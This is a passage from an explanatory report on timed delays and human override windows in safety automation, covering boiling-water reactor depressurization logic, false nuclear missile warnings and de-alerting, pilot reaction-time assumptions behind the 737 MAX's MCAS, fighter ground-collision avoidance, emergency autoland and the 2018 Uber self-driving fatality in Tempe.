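These reactors also have two copies of the logic, and either one can open all the valves. In the designs described by Richards and colleagues, each copy has two halves that must agree. As an invented example, suppose each half has a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal and a 1 percent chance of missing a real one, and all errors are independent. Both halves of one copy would give a false signal together 1 time in 10,000, so the chance that either copy does so is about 1 in 5,000. One copy would miss a real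 event about 2 percent of the time, and both copies would miss it about 1 time in 2,500. A single half acting alone would make either mistake 1 time in 100. The improvement would be smaller if the halves shared a fault.

Some designs allow less than two minutes for someone to understand an accident. When General Electric proposed a 29-second timer for a new reactor, NRC staff asked the company to justify it, calling it a very short time for operators to intervene. NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on November 20 and 21, 1991* (1992) records the company's reply that the delay gave emergency generators, pumps and valves time to start and helped prevent spurious depressurization, and was not meant to give operators time to act. The staff then asked for a formal check that the finished design would contain the 29-second setting.

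### Pressing reset every two minutes

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, reactor owners wrote new emergency procedures based on symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that operators could respond before diagnosing the cause. Some of these procedures require operators to prevent depressurization for much longer than two minutes.

One such case is when the control rods fail to stop the nuclear reaction and operators inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. Opening the valves would let the low-pressure pumps pour in cold water without boron, which could increase the reactor's power. In another case, the water has fallen below Level 1 but still covers the fuel. The procedures generally let operators wait to vent until the water reaches the top of the fuel, while the automatic system would vent earlier.

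The operators' reset button restarted the two-minute delay but did not cancel the action, so somebody had to press it at least once every two minutes for as long as the signals lasted. The BWR Owners' Group called this "cumbersome at best" and said it took up a significant part of an operator's time. Half an hour would require about 15 presses. If the operator had a 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance of missing at least one would be about 14 percent.

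Operators could also block the action by locking out every low-pressure pump, which would make the pump check fail. But the plant might need some of those pumps to cool the pool that receives the steam, so the owners proposed an inhibit switch, which prevents automatic depressurization until someone turns the switch off.

An inhibit switch creates a different risk, because an operator may forget that it is on. The group expected the switch to have a negligible effect on reliability because operators could already block the system. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a distracted operator who doesn't press the reset button lets the system vent, while one who forgets to turn off the switch keeps it from venting.

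### Eight options for the logic

The NRC had asked for the study because some accidents, such as a steam pipe break outside the drywell, do not raise the drywell pressure. Without the drywell signal, the original logic would not start, and an operator would have to open the valves by hand.

The BWR Owners' Group estimated that operators had at least 30 to 40 minutes to do this before the fuel's metal casing overheated, even if the reactor started at full power and no high-pressure pump was working. Nuclear Engineering International gives about 20 minutes for a similar case, but that is the time until the water falls to the top of the fuel, which happens before the casing overheats.

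The group compared the existing logic with seven changes:

| Option | Drywell pressure signal | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Required, as before | None |
| 2 | Removed | Inhibit switch |
| 3 | Removed | Wait until water reaches the top of the fuel |
| 4 | Bypassed after about 8 minutes of low water | Inhibit switch |
| 5 | Bypassed after about 8 minutes of low water | Wait until water reaches the top of the fuel |
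| 6 | High pool temperature can replace it | Inhibit switch |
| 7 | High pool temperature can replace it | Wait until water reaches the top of the fuel |
| 8 | Required, as before | Inhibit switch |

Removing the drywell signal was the simplest change, since it needed only some rewiring. But in some older reactors, a small backup cooling system could keep the fuel covered without raising the water above Level 1 within two minutes. Depressurization would then go ahead needlessly unless an operator stopped it.

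The eight-minute bypass reduced this problem. Together with the original two-minute timer, it would open the valves about ten minutes after the water level reached Level 1. Earlier analyses had shown that the fuel would stay adequately cooled with a ten-minute delay. The bypass timer also had to run long enough for the water level to recover after a failed shutdown, so that the valves would not open while operators were injecting boron.

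The pool temperature options needed many sensors and expensive equipment to average their readings, and the group was not sure that any temperature setting would work. The setting had to be low enough for the valves to open in a real emergency but high enough for them to stay closed after a failed shutdown. Moving the trigger to the top of the fuel would also be expensive because many plants would need new instruments.

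The group compared the options using fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that can lead to an event, and found that more automation did not significantly change the likelihood of a spurious depressurization. Bypassing or removing a required signal made false automatic action slightly more likely. But it also made mistaken manual action slightly less likely, because operators who know that the job depends on them may open the valves too readily, believing this is the cautious choice.

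This finding is based on conceptual designs, and the group acknowledged that it could not quantify reliability precisely. The owners also had a financial interest in avoiding expensive changes. They concluded that the existing system was adequate with the new procedures, but an inhibit switch combined with any of the three changes to the drywell signal would provide further assurance.

Many plants changed their logic, and the bypass timer is now part of the standard designs that Richards and colleagues describe. In 2022 an industry task force proposed letting a reactor run for 30 days with a faulty bypass timer, up from a maximum of eight days. NRC staff questioned the change, and the task force withdrew it after recognizing that the manual start buttons could be out of service over the same period, which could leave a plant unable to start depressurization.

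### Grace periods

A veto window gives operators a chance to act, but a plant's safety should not depend on whether they do. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a grace period as the time after an event during which a safety function is assured without anyone having to act. Automatic equipment can provide this period, as can a physical feature of the plant, such as a large store of water. Process safety time is the time until harm occurs if nothing intervenes, whereas automatic systems may intervene many times during a grace period.

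In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, says that safety systems should usually keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators to start, moderate or disable them. The period begins when the instruments indicate that protective action is needed. Operators may act sooner, but the designer's case that the plant is safe should not depend on their doing so.

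Because the guideline includes the words "moderate or disable," a depressurization system that starts by itself still falls short if an operator has to switch it off ten minutes later to prevent harm. By that standard, the eight-minute bypass is better than simply removing the drywell signal, because it leaves fewer cases in which someone has to intervene quickly.

The NRC also considered setting criteria for safety-related operator actions. Its *Item B-17 Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, symptom-based procedures and completed safety examinations of individual plants.

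Automating an action to avoid relying on people can make it happen too early. After a large leak, some pressurized water reactors draw emergency cooling water from a tank, then must switch to water collected on the containment floor before the tank runs dry. Switching too soon could leave the pumps with too little water. The NRC's *Issue 24 Automatic ECCS Switchover to Recirculation* found that automation reduced the risk of human error but slightly increased the risk of switching by mistake.

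Newer reactors have much longer grace periods. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to keep the fuel cool for 72 hours after an accident without operators or mains power, using gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas. Valves still have to move into position once at the start. People then have three days to bring in water and equipment, and a new shift has time to find the first shift's mistakes.

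### Delays before a reactor shuts down

Shutting down a reactor, known as a trip, is usually the safe response to a doubtful reading, but it also stops the reactor from supplying electricity and puts demands on equipment that may fail.

*BWR Owners' Group Evaluations of NUREG-0737 Requirements II.K.3.16 and II.K.3.18* (Waters, 1981) analyzes a chain of events that can start when a boiling water reactor closes its main steam lines. The pressure rises and relief valves open. If a valve then sticks open, the vessel keeps losing water, so closing the steam lines too readily can contribute to an accident. Faults in the water supply control system caused about 0.7 steam line closures per plant each year.

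Some pressurized water reactors use a trip time delay to reduce needless trips. In these reactors, hot water from the core boils a separate supply of water in steam generators. A low water level there normally trips the reactor, because the core could lose its way to shed heat. But the level can also dip briefly when operators add cold water, which collapses some of the steam bubbles. This happens especially during startup, when the flow is hard to control.

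The delay gives the water level time to recover. It is longer at lower power, because the remaining water lasts longer, and shorter if several steam generators have low water. As a rough illustration, water that would last 30 seconds at full power would last about 300 seconds at 10 percent power. A four-minute delay could be safe at 10 percent power but would be far too long at full power, so the trip is immediate at high power.

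Moving the threshold can work better than delaying the response. Before 1975, boiling water reactors closed their steam lines when the pressure fell to between 850 and 880 psi, which was so close to normal that noise in a sensing line could trigger a closure. General Electric lowered the setting to 825 psi. According to the analysis Waters submitted, lowering it further would reduce the demands on relief valves by less than 1 percent, so the first change had already brought most of the benefit.

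The NRC's *Review of BWR Owners' Group Licensing Topical Report NEDO-32291* (Collins, 1994) also assessed the effects of instruments responding five seconds late. The purpose was to let plants stop testing the instruments' response times, so the review concerned slow instruments, not a mandatory delay. For a trip on high pressure, the margin of 80 to 100 psi would shrink by 10 to 15 psi. If one of the emergency cooling systems responded 11 seconds late, the peak temperature of the fuel casing would rise by about 84°F from a realistic estimate of 1,000°F, still below the limit of 2,200°F.

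Collins concluded that a five-second delay would have no significant effect on safety, although some functions needed a separate analysis at each plant. A designer could use that time for a confirmation window, unless the plant has already used it to allow for slower instruments.

### Four false missile warnings

In the United States, a missile warning does not launch anything by itself, because only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The decision is therefore an approval gate. The president can withhold approval indefinitely, but the practical deadline for a decision is the arrival of the incoming missiles, which could destroy US missiles in their silos and kill the people who would give the order.

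A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Officers then have to assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options. Silo crews need a few more minutes to carry out an order. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), Ronald Reagan complained of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

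At least four warnings during and after the Cold War were serious enough to set off emergency procedures or reach senior officials:

| Date | Apparent threat | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | Large Soviet attack | Test data running on a live US warning computer |
| June 3 and 6, 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | Failed chip in US communications equipment |
| September 26, 1983 | Five US missiles | Soviet satellites misread sunlight reflected from clouds |
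| January 25, 1995 | Possible missile from a US submarine | Norwegian research rocket |

In 1979, US officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. They ruled out an attack in about six minutes, but fighters had already taken off. In 1980, the numbers on different displays did not match, and the sensors again showed no missiles, but bomber crews had already started their engines. In both cases, officers caught the error by checking a separate source.

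Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, did not have radar confirmation in time, because ground radar could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon. He reported the alarm as false anyway, partly because he thought a real American attack would probably involve far more than five missiles. He was judging what an enemy would do, and he later admitted he had been far from certain.

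Norway had told Russia about the 1995 launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. Officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorize a nuclear response. The rocket's path soon showed that it was not heading for Russia.

Specialists disagree about how close these incidents came to causing a launch. Defenders of the current arrangements point out that the checks worked all four times, but four successes are weak evidence about a rare failure. Checks that failed once in ten serious alarms would still work four times in a row about two-thirds of the time. None of the four alarms came during a war between nuclear powers, when an attack would have seemed more plausible.

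### Proposals to lengthen the wait

De-alerting means changing nuclear forces so that they cannot launch quickly, even after a valid order. This mandatory delay between approval and launch gives leaders time to discover a mistake and removes the option of launching before incoming missiles land.

Governments have lengthened the time needed to launch nuclear weapons before by taking some of them off alert. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. The missiles were already due for elimination, which made the decision easier. Mikhail Gorbachev responded the following month by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. In 1994, the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this added almost no delay because crews could restore the targets within moments.

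Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, proposed measures that would take longer to reverse. One was to pin open a safety switch in each US missile silo, as crews had done with the Minuteman II, so that someone would have to visit the silo before a launch. Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, proposed storing warheads some distance from their missiles and having observers from the other side count them. In 2012, a commission chaired by the retired general James Cartwright for the disarmament group Global Zero recommended a posture in which forces would need 24 to 72 hours to prepare an attack.

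The United States has about 400 missiles in silos. If their switches were pinned and 50 teams each needed two hours per silo to remove the pins, including travel, the whole force would be ready in 16 hours. A smaller attack could come much sooner, because the first 50 missiles would be ready after two hours.

Some measures are easier to verify than others. Satellites could detect earth piled over silo doors and machines clearing it away, but inspectors or tamper-evident seals would have to confirm the position of a switch inside a silo. Observers at a warhead store could report any removal but could not stop it. Submarines are the hardest case because their safety depends on staying hidden, and regular proof of their status could help an enemy find them.

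Inspections also need political agreement. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A country can still take weapons off alert without a treaty, as Bush did, but its rival then has to decide how much to trust a change it cannot verify.

### First strikes and the race to re-alert

The main objection is that forces that cannot launch quickly are easier to destroy, so each side might rush to return its weapons to alert in a crisis. The 2010 US *Nuclear Posture Review* rejected lower alert rates for this reason, arguing that an adversary would have an incentive to attack before US forces were back on alert.

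The danger of one side re-alerting its missiles in secret depends on how quickly the other side notices. If both need 24 hours to re-alert, and the second side notices after six hours and starts at once, it will finish six hours behind. Noticing after one hour would reduce that gap to one hour. A side that can re-alert faster also gains the difference between the two re-alerting times. Good verification and similar re-alerting times therefore make a secret start less useful. A longer delay for both sides does not by itself widen the gap.

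A lead of a few hours is also worth little if the other side can still retaliate. Supporters of de-alerting rely mainly on submarines for that retaliation. A submarine at sea can wait a day or a month before launching because the enemy does not know where it is. This argument is stronger for the United States than for Russia, which keeps fewer submarines at sea and depends more on land-based missiles. Equal delays would therefore put Russia at greater risk and give it reason to want a shorter one.

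Re-alerting could also make a crisis worse by looking like preparation for an attack, even if a leader ordered it only as a precaution. Supporters of de-alerting reply that a race to re-alert lasting hours or days leaves time for a telephone call, whereas a false warning today may leave minutes. Both dangers are plausible. Which is greater depends on whether an accidental launch is more likely than a deliberate attack on a force that is still re-alerting, and there is no record of either to estimate the odds from.

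A government could avoid the re-alerting problem by keeping its missiles ready but giving up plans to launch on warning alone. It would wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating. This requires no new hardware and leaves the submarines as they are. But a rival could not verify the policy, and a leader could abandon it during an alarm.

### Promises of human control

Governments have been more willing to promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons than to guarantee that person more time. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in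 Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These statements rule out a fully automatic launch, but they would still allow a president to approve a launch within six minutes based on a false warning. The US commitment goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers the information that reaches the president, where the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose. None of the three sets a minimum time for checking a warning.

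In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The resolution called for human control over the use of these weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

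## Pilot reaction time and last-moment intervention in aircraft

Aviation regulators set out how many seconds a pilot may need to notice a fault and react, whereas no rule guarantees a president a minimum time to check a missile warning. Designers then build aircraft systems that stay safe if the pilot acts within the regulators' time. Some newer systems instead leave the pilot in control and intervene only at the last moment when they can still save the aircraft.

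### The seconds a pilot is allowed

US law is vague about reaction times. *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* requires that an autopilot fault not create a hazardous deviation, assuming that the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies numbers in its guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014). A test pilot introduces a fault, waits until an ordinary pilot flying on instruments would recognize it, and then waits again before starting to recover. The table gives the times for a sudden fault.

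| Phase of flight | Recognition, at least | Further wait before recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 1 s | 3 s |
| Manoeuvring and approach | 1 s | 1 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | 1 s | none |

The times are shorter near the ground because the guidance assumes that pilots watch the aircraft more closely there. An older FAA edition justified the delays on the grounds that at least one pilot had to monitor the autopilot at all times. It also stated that the three seconds start when the pilot recognizes the fault, which may be long after a slowly developing fault begins. The current guidance warns that a sideways drift in cruise can go unnoticed for a significant period unless the aircraft has an alarm for excessive bank.

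The reaction time helps determine how low a pilot may use the autopilot. On an approach without vertical guidance, the limit for a basic autopilot is typically 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost in the worst fault, whichever is higher. If the aircraft would lose 60 feet in the worst fault, the pilot has to take over by 120 feet. If a fault pushes the aircraft down with a steady acceleration, the height lost grows with the square of the time, so doubling the height allows for a reaction that takes only about 1.4 times as long.

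### Collision warnings

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft in two stages. It tracks signals from nearby aircraft and estimates the time to their closest approach. For example, two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 25 seconds from closest approach.

According to FAA (2012), a traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The crew usually has 10 to 15 seconds between the two. According to FAA slides, TCAS limits needless manoeuvres by withholding the resolution advisory if it calculates that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

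TCAS is designed for pilots who start to respond within five seconds of a first resolution advisory, and within two and a half seconds if the system later strengthens or reverses the instruction. The next table shows how far an aircraft in level flight would climb by the time of closest approach if it accelerated upward at 0.25 g until it reached 1,500 feet per minute.

| Warning time | Pilot starts after 5 s | Pilot starts after 10 s |
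|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 210 feet | 85 feet |
| 25 s | 460 feet | 335 feet |
| 35 s | 710 feet | 585 feet |

Responding five seconds later reduces the climb by 125 feet in every case, but at low altitude, where warnings are shortest, that is more than half of the climb. TCAS aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, to which the other aircraft may contribute. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that a slow response could greatly reduce or cancel the protection TCAS provides, and mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance as one cause.

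In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed a TCAS advisory to descend, while the other had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. According to an FAA booklet, the later TCAS version 7.1 is better at reversing an advisory when one aircraft is following another up or down. Some Airbus autopilots can now fly the advised manoeuvre, which removes most of the pilot's reaction time.

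### MCAS and its five-second pause

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, showed that assumptions about pilot reaction time can be badly wrong. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack was already high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

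The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic of MCAS. The system activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a single angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. It could then move the stabilizer for about ten seconds to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they did so, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

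MCAS checked the same sensor after each pause, and the sensor stayed wrong, so the pause did not work as a confirmation window. On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, the faulty sensor data came in brief spikes. Using the switches on the control wheel delayed MCAS's next movement of the stabilizer but did not prevent it, much as a reactor operator's reset button restarts the timer for depressurization.

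On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each movement, but only partly at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches and landed safely.

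On March 10, 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS first moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain began to reverse the movement with the trim switches about three seconds after it ended. MCAS activated again five seconds after that correction. The crew then used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor, but the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorder shows two short nose-up corrections about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had apparently turned the motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

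### The assumption of four seconds

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not a failed sensor.

On the real flights, the failed sensor also triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. According to the NTSB, neither the tests nor the safety assessment considered how these warnings together would affect a crew's choice of procedure.

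JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, traced the wider problem to the FAA's test guidance. The manufacturers' association GAMA summarizes the review's findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). The guidance had test pilots, who knew exactly which fault was coming, wait one second for recognition and three seconds for reaction before responding. Manufacturers seemed to have added these delays together and concluded that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, even though the delays did not measure how fast a surprised crew would act.

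The Ethiopian captain first used the switches to correct the stabilizer about 12 seconds after it began to move. MCAS moved it by roughly a quarter of a degree per second, up to 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have had about one degree to correct, but one who took more than ten seconds would have had the full 2.5. A Boeing document of June 2018 noted that a pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing lists a slide based on that document under the words "10 seconds catastrophic".

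The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no studies that supported the pilot reaction times in the FAA's guidance. In several FAA experiments, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to recognize and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots found reaction times much longer than those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. In a small study reported in Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Another Flight Safety Foundation article cites research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds.

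Four seconds may still be reasonable for a fault with one obvious sign and one obvious remedy. JATR acknowledged that response time depends on the malfunction, the circumstances and the pilot. A single number makes aircraft easier to compare, but a designer who relies on it has to show that crews can respond that quickly with all the alarms sounding.

### What changed after the crashes

Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It activates MCAS only once each time the angle becomes too high, and limits how far MCAS moves the stabilizer so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes make the pilots' reaction time much less critical.

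The rules on reaction times have changed more slowly. A US law passed in 2020 requires manufacturers of new airliners to base their designs on realistic response times, supported by tests or analysis, but the requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations. In the meantime, the FAA is examining manufacturers' assumptions more closely, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to revise its guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. The FAA's website lists the 2014 circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, as active.

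Better data on pilot reaction times are hard to obtain. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the US transport department concluded the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure during the 737 MAX's recertification. In December 2025 the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, which covers choosing pilots for such tests.

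### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not depend on the pilot to react. It protects fighter pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or too busy to notice the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of this kind account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. The pilot keeps control, even in a steep dive, until that path no longer clears the terrain by the margin. The system then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and returns control to the pilot.

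The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose, so they would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them. A pilot can also override an automatic recovery.

A simplified calculation shows why the system waits so long. If the pull-up follows part of a circle, then

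height lost = speed² ÷ upward acceleration × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, or 675 feet per second, descends at about 480 feet per second. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the path upward once gravity is subtracted, and the aircraft loses about 1,040 feet during the recovery. A warning that gives the pilot four seconds to react before pulling up would therefore have to come at about 2,950 feet. Many deliberate dives go lower than that. An automatic recovery doesn't need to allow time for human recognition, so it can start much later and interrupt far fewer of these dives.

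This delay is calculated back from the predicted crash, rather than forward from the trigger like a fixed delay, so it is shorter in a steeper or faster dive. It gives the pilot as much time as possible to recover unaided, but it uses nearly all the available time, leaving only the safety margin to cover errors in the map, the aircraft's position or its predicted path.

### Saves and misses

Flight tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. With no failures in that many independent trials, the true failure rate in similar conditions is probably below about 0.2 percent. But tests may not include the conditions that lead to real crashes.

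Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, though this count is undated and is the highest of several published. One of the pilots was a student in Arizona who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up and pulled harder. Some of the saved pilots might have recovered without help, but they would have had very little time, because the system waits until recovery is barely possible.

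A count of saves does not give a success rate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. That figure can apply only to aircraft that have the system and working sensors and computers.

Taiwan's older F-16s do not yet have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from another pilot woke him. On January 6, 2026, another F-16 disappeared at night off the east coast. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that its pilot had described a mission computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude. Auto GCAS might not have saved him. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*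 (2026), a former F-16 instructor said that the system needs data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

The older jets have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring and a special computer. Taiwan's defence minister hoped to finish the work by the end of 2027. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy also planned to install the system, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel would fit it to its F-16s.

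### Landing without a pilot

An emergency autoland system can wait longer before acting, because an autopilot can hold a sound aircraft steady until its fuel runs low. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a small turboprop, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It also warns controllers and other pilots by radio.

A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself when nobody seems to be flying. On some aircraft, the avionics first ask a pilot who has been inactive for a while to respond. If the pilot doesn't, the autopilot descends to thicker air, where a pilot short of oxygen may recover. Autoland takes over only if the pilot still doesn't respond. A pilot can still cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot, so the chance to veto it effectively lasts throughout the flight.

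Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system activated once the pressure fell below a set limit, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It reported by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they chose to leave the system on while they dealt with the emergency.

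Autoland had therefore activated on an incorrect assessment of the crew's condition, but this did little harm because the aircraft needed to land anyway. A false activation in crowded airspace could be more disruptive, because controllers would have to clear other aircraft out of the way.

### Brakes that waited for the ground

Unlike Autoland, which acts when a pilot does not, an interlock can hold back an action the pilot has requested until sensors show that it is safe. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind and came in fast, slightly banked to the right, but the wind had shifted and was partly behind them.

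The right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. Until then, the aircraft's logic blocked two of its main ways to slow down. Reverse thrust required weight on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, required either weight on both legs or fast-spinning wheels on both sides. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working because the wheels were sliding on water and turning too slowly. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, killing two of the 70 people on board.

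The aircraft used up 755 metres in those nine seconds, more than a quarter of the runway. The interlock had no time limit, so its delay lasted as long as the left wheels stayed in the air. It also blocked the spoilers, which would have pressed the aircraft down and helped produce the wheel contact the interlock required.

Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, but also cited these design features. The interlock was meant to prevent thrust reversers from deploying in flight, as one did in 1991 on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. After Warsaw, a modification to the A320 reduced the weight that each leg had to register. Later versions can also partly raise the spoilers when only one leg is on the ground, which helps bring the other down.

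## Delays before braking and before handing over in cars

On March 18, 2018, a car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software held back emergency braking for one second. The delay was shorter than the one at Warsaw, where the interlock held back an airliner's spoilers for nine seconds. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

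The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's final accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events that the car recorded. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
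| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 44.8 mph | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The classification changed to bicycle, soon with a predicted path along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The classification changed to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around it |
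| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The classification changed back to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and the one-second hold began |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The hold ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The speed fell during the hold because the car was already slowing for a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

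The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Similarly, an unlatched timer may never run out if its signal flickers.

### What the hold was for

Uber called the hold "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³.

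During the hold, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Needless hard braking is dangerous if another car is close behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB does not say whether needless braking contributed to any of these.

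The hold was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert when it began. An operator who was not already watching the road had no way of knowing about it. The first alert came when the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the system braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

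### What an earlier start could have achieved

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the hold began. For a constant deceleration, a textbook formula gives the speed at that point:

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance

The table applies it to a car that starts braking at that moment from 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). Two rows need a slightly longer calculation because in them the deceleration builds up gradually.

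| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit | about 35 mph |
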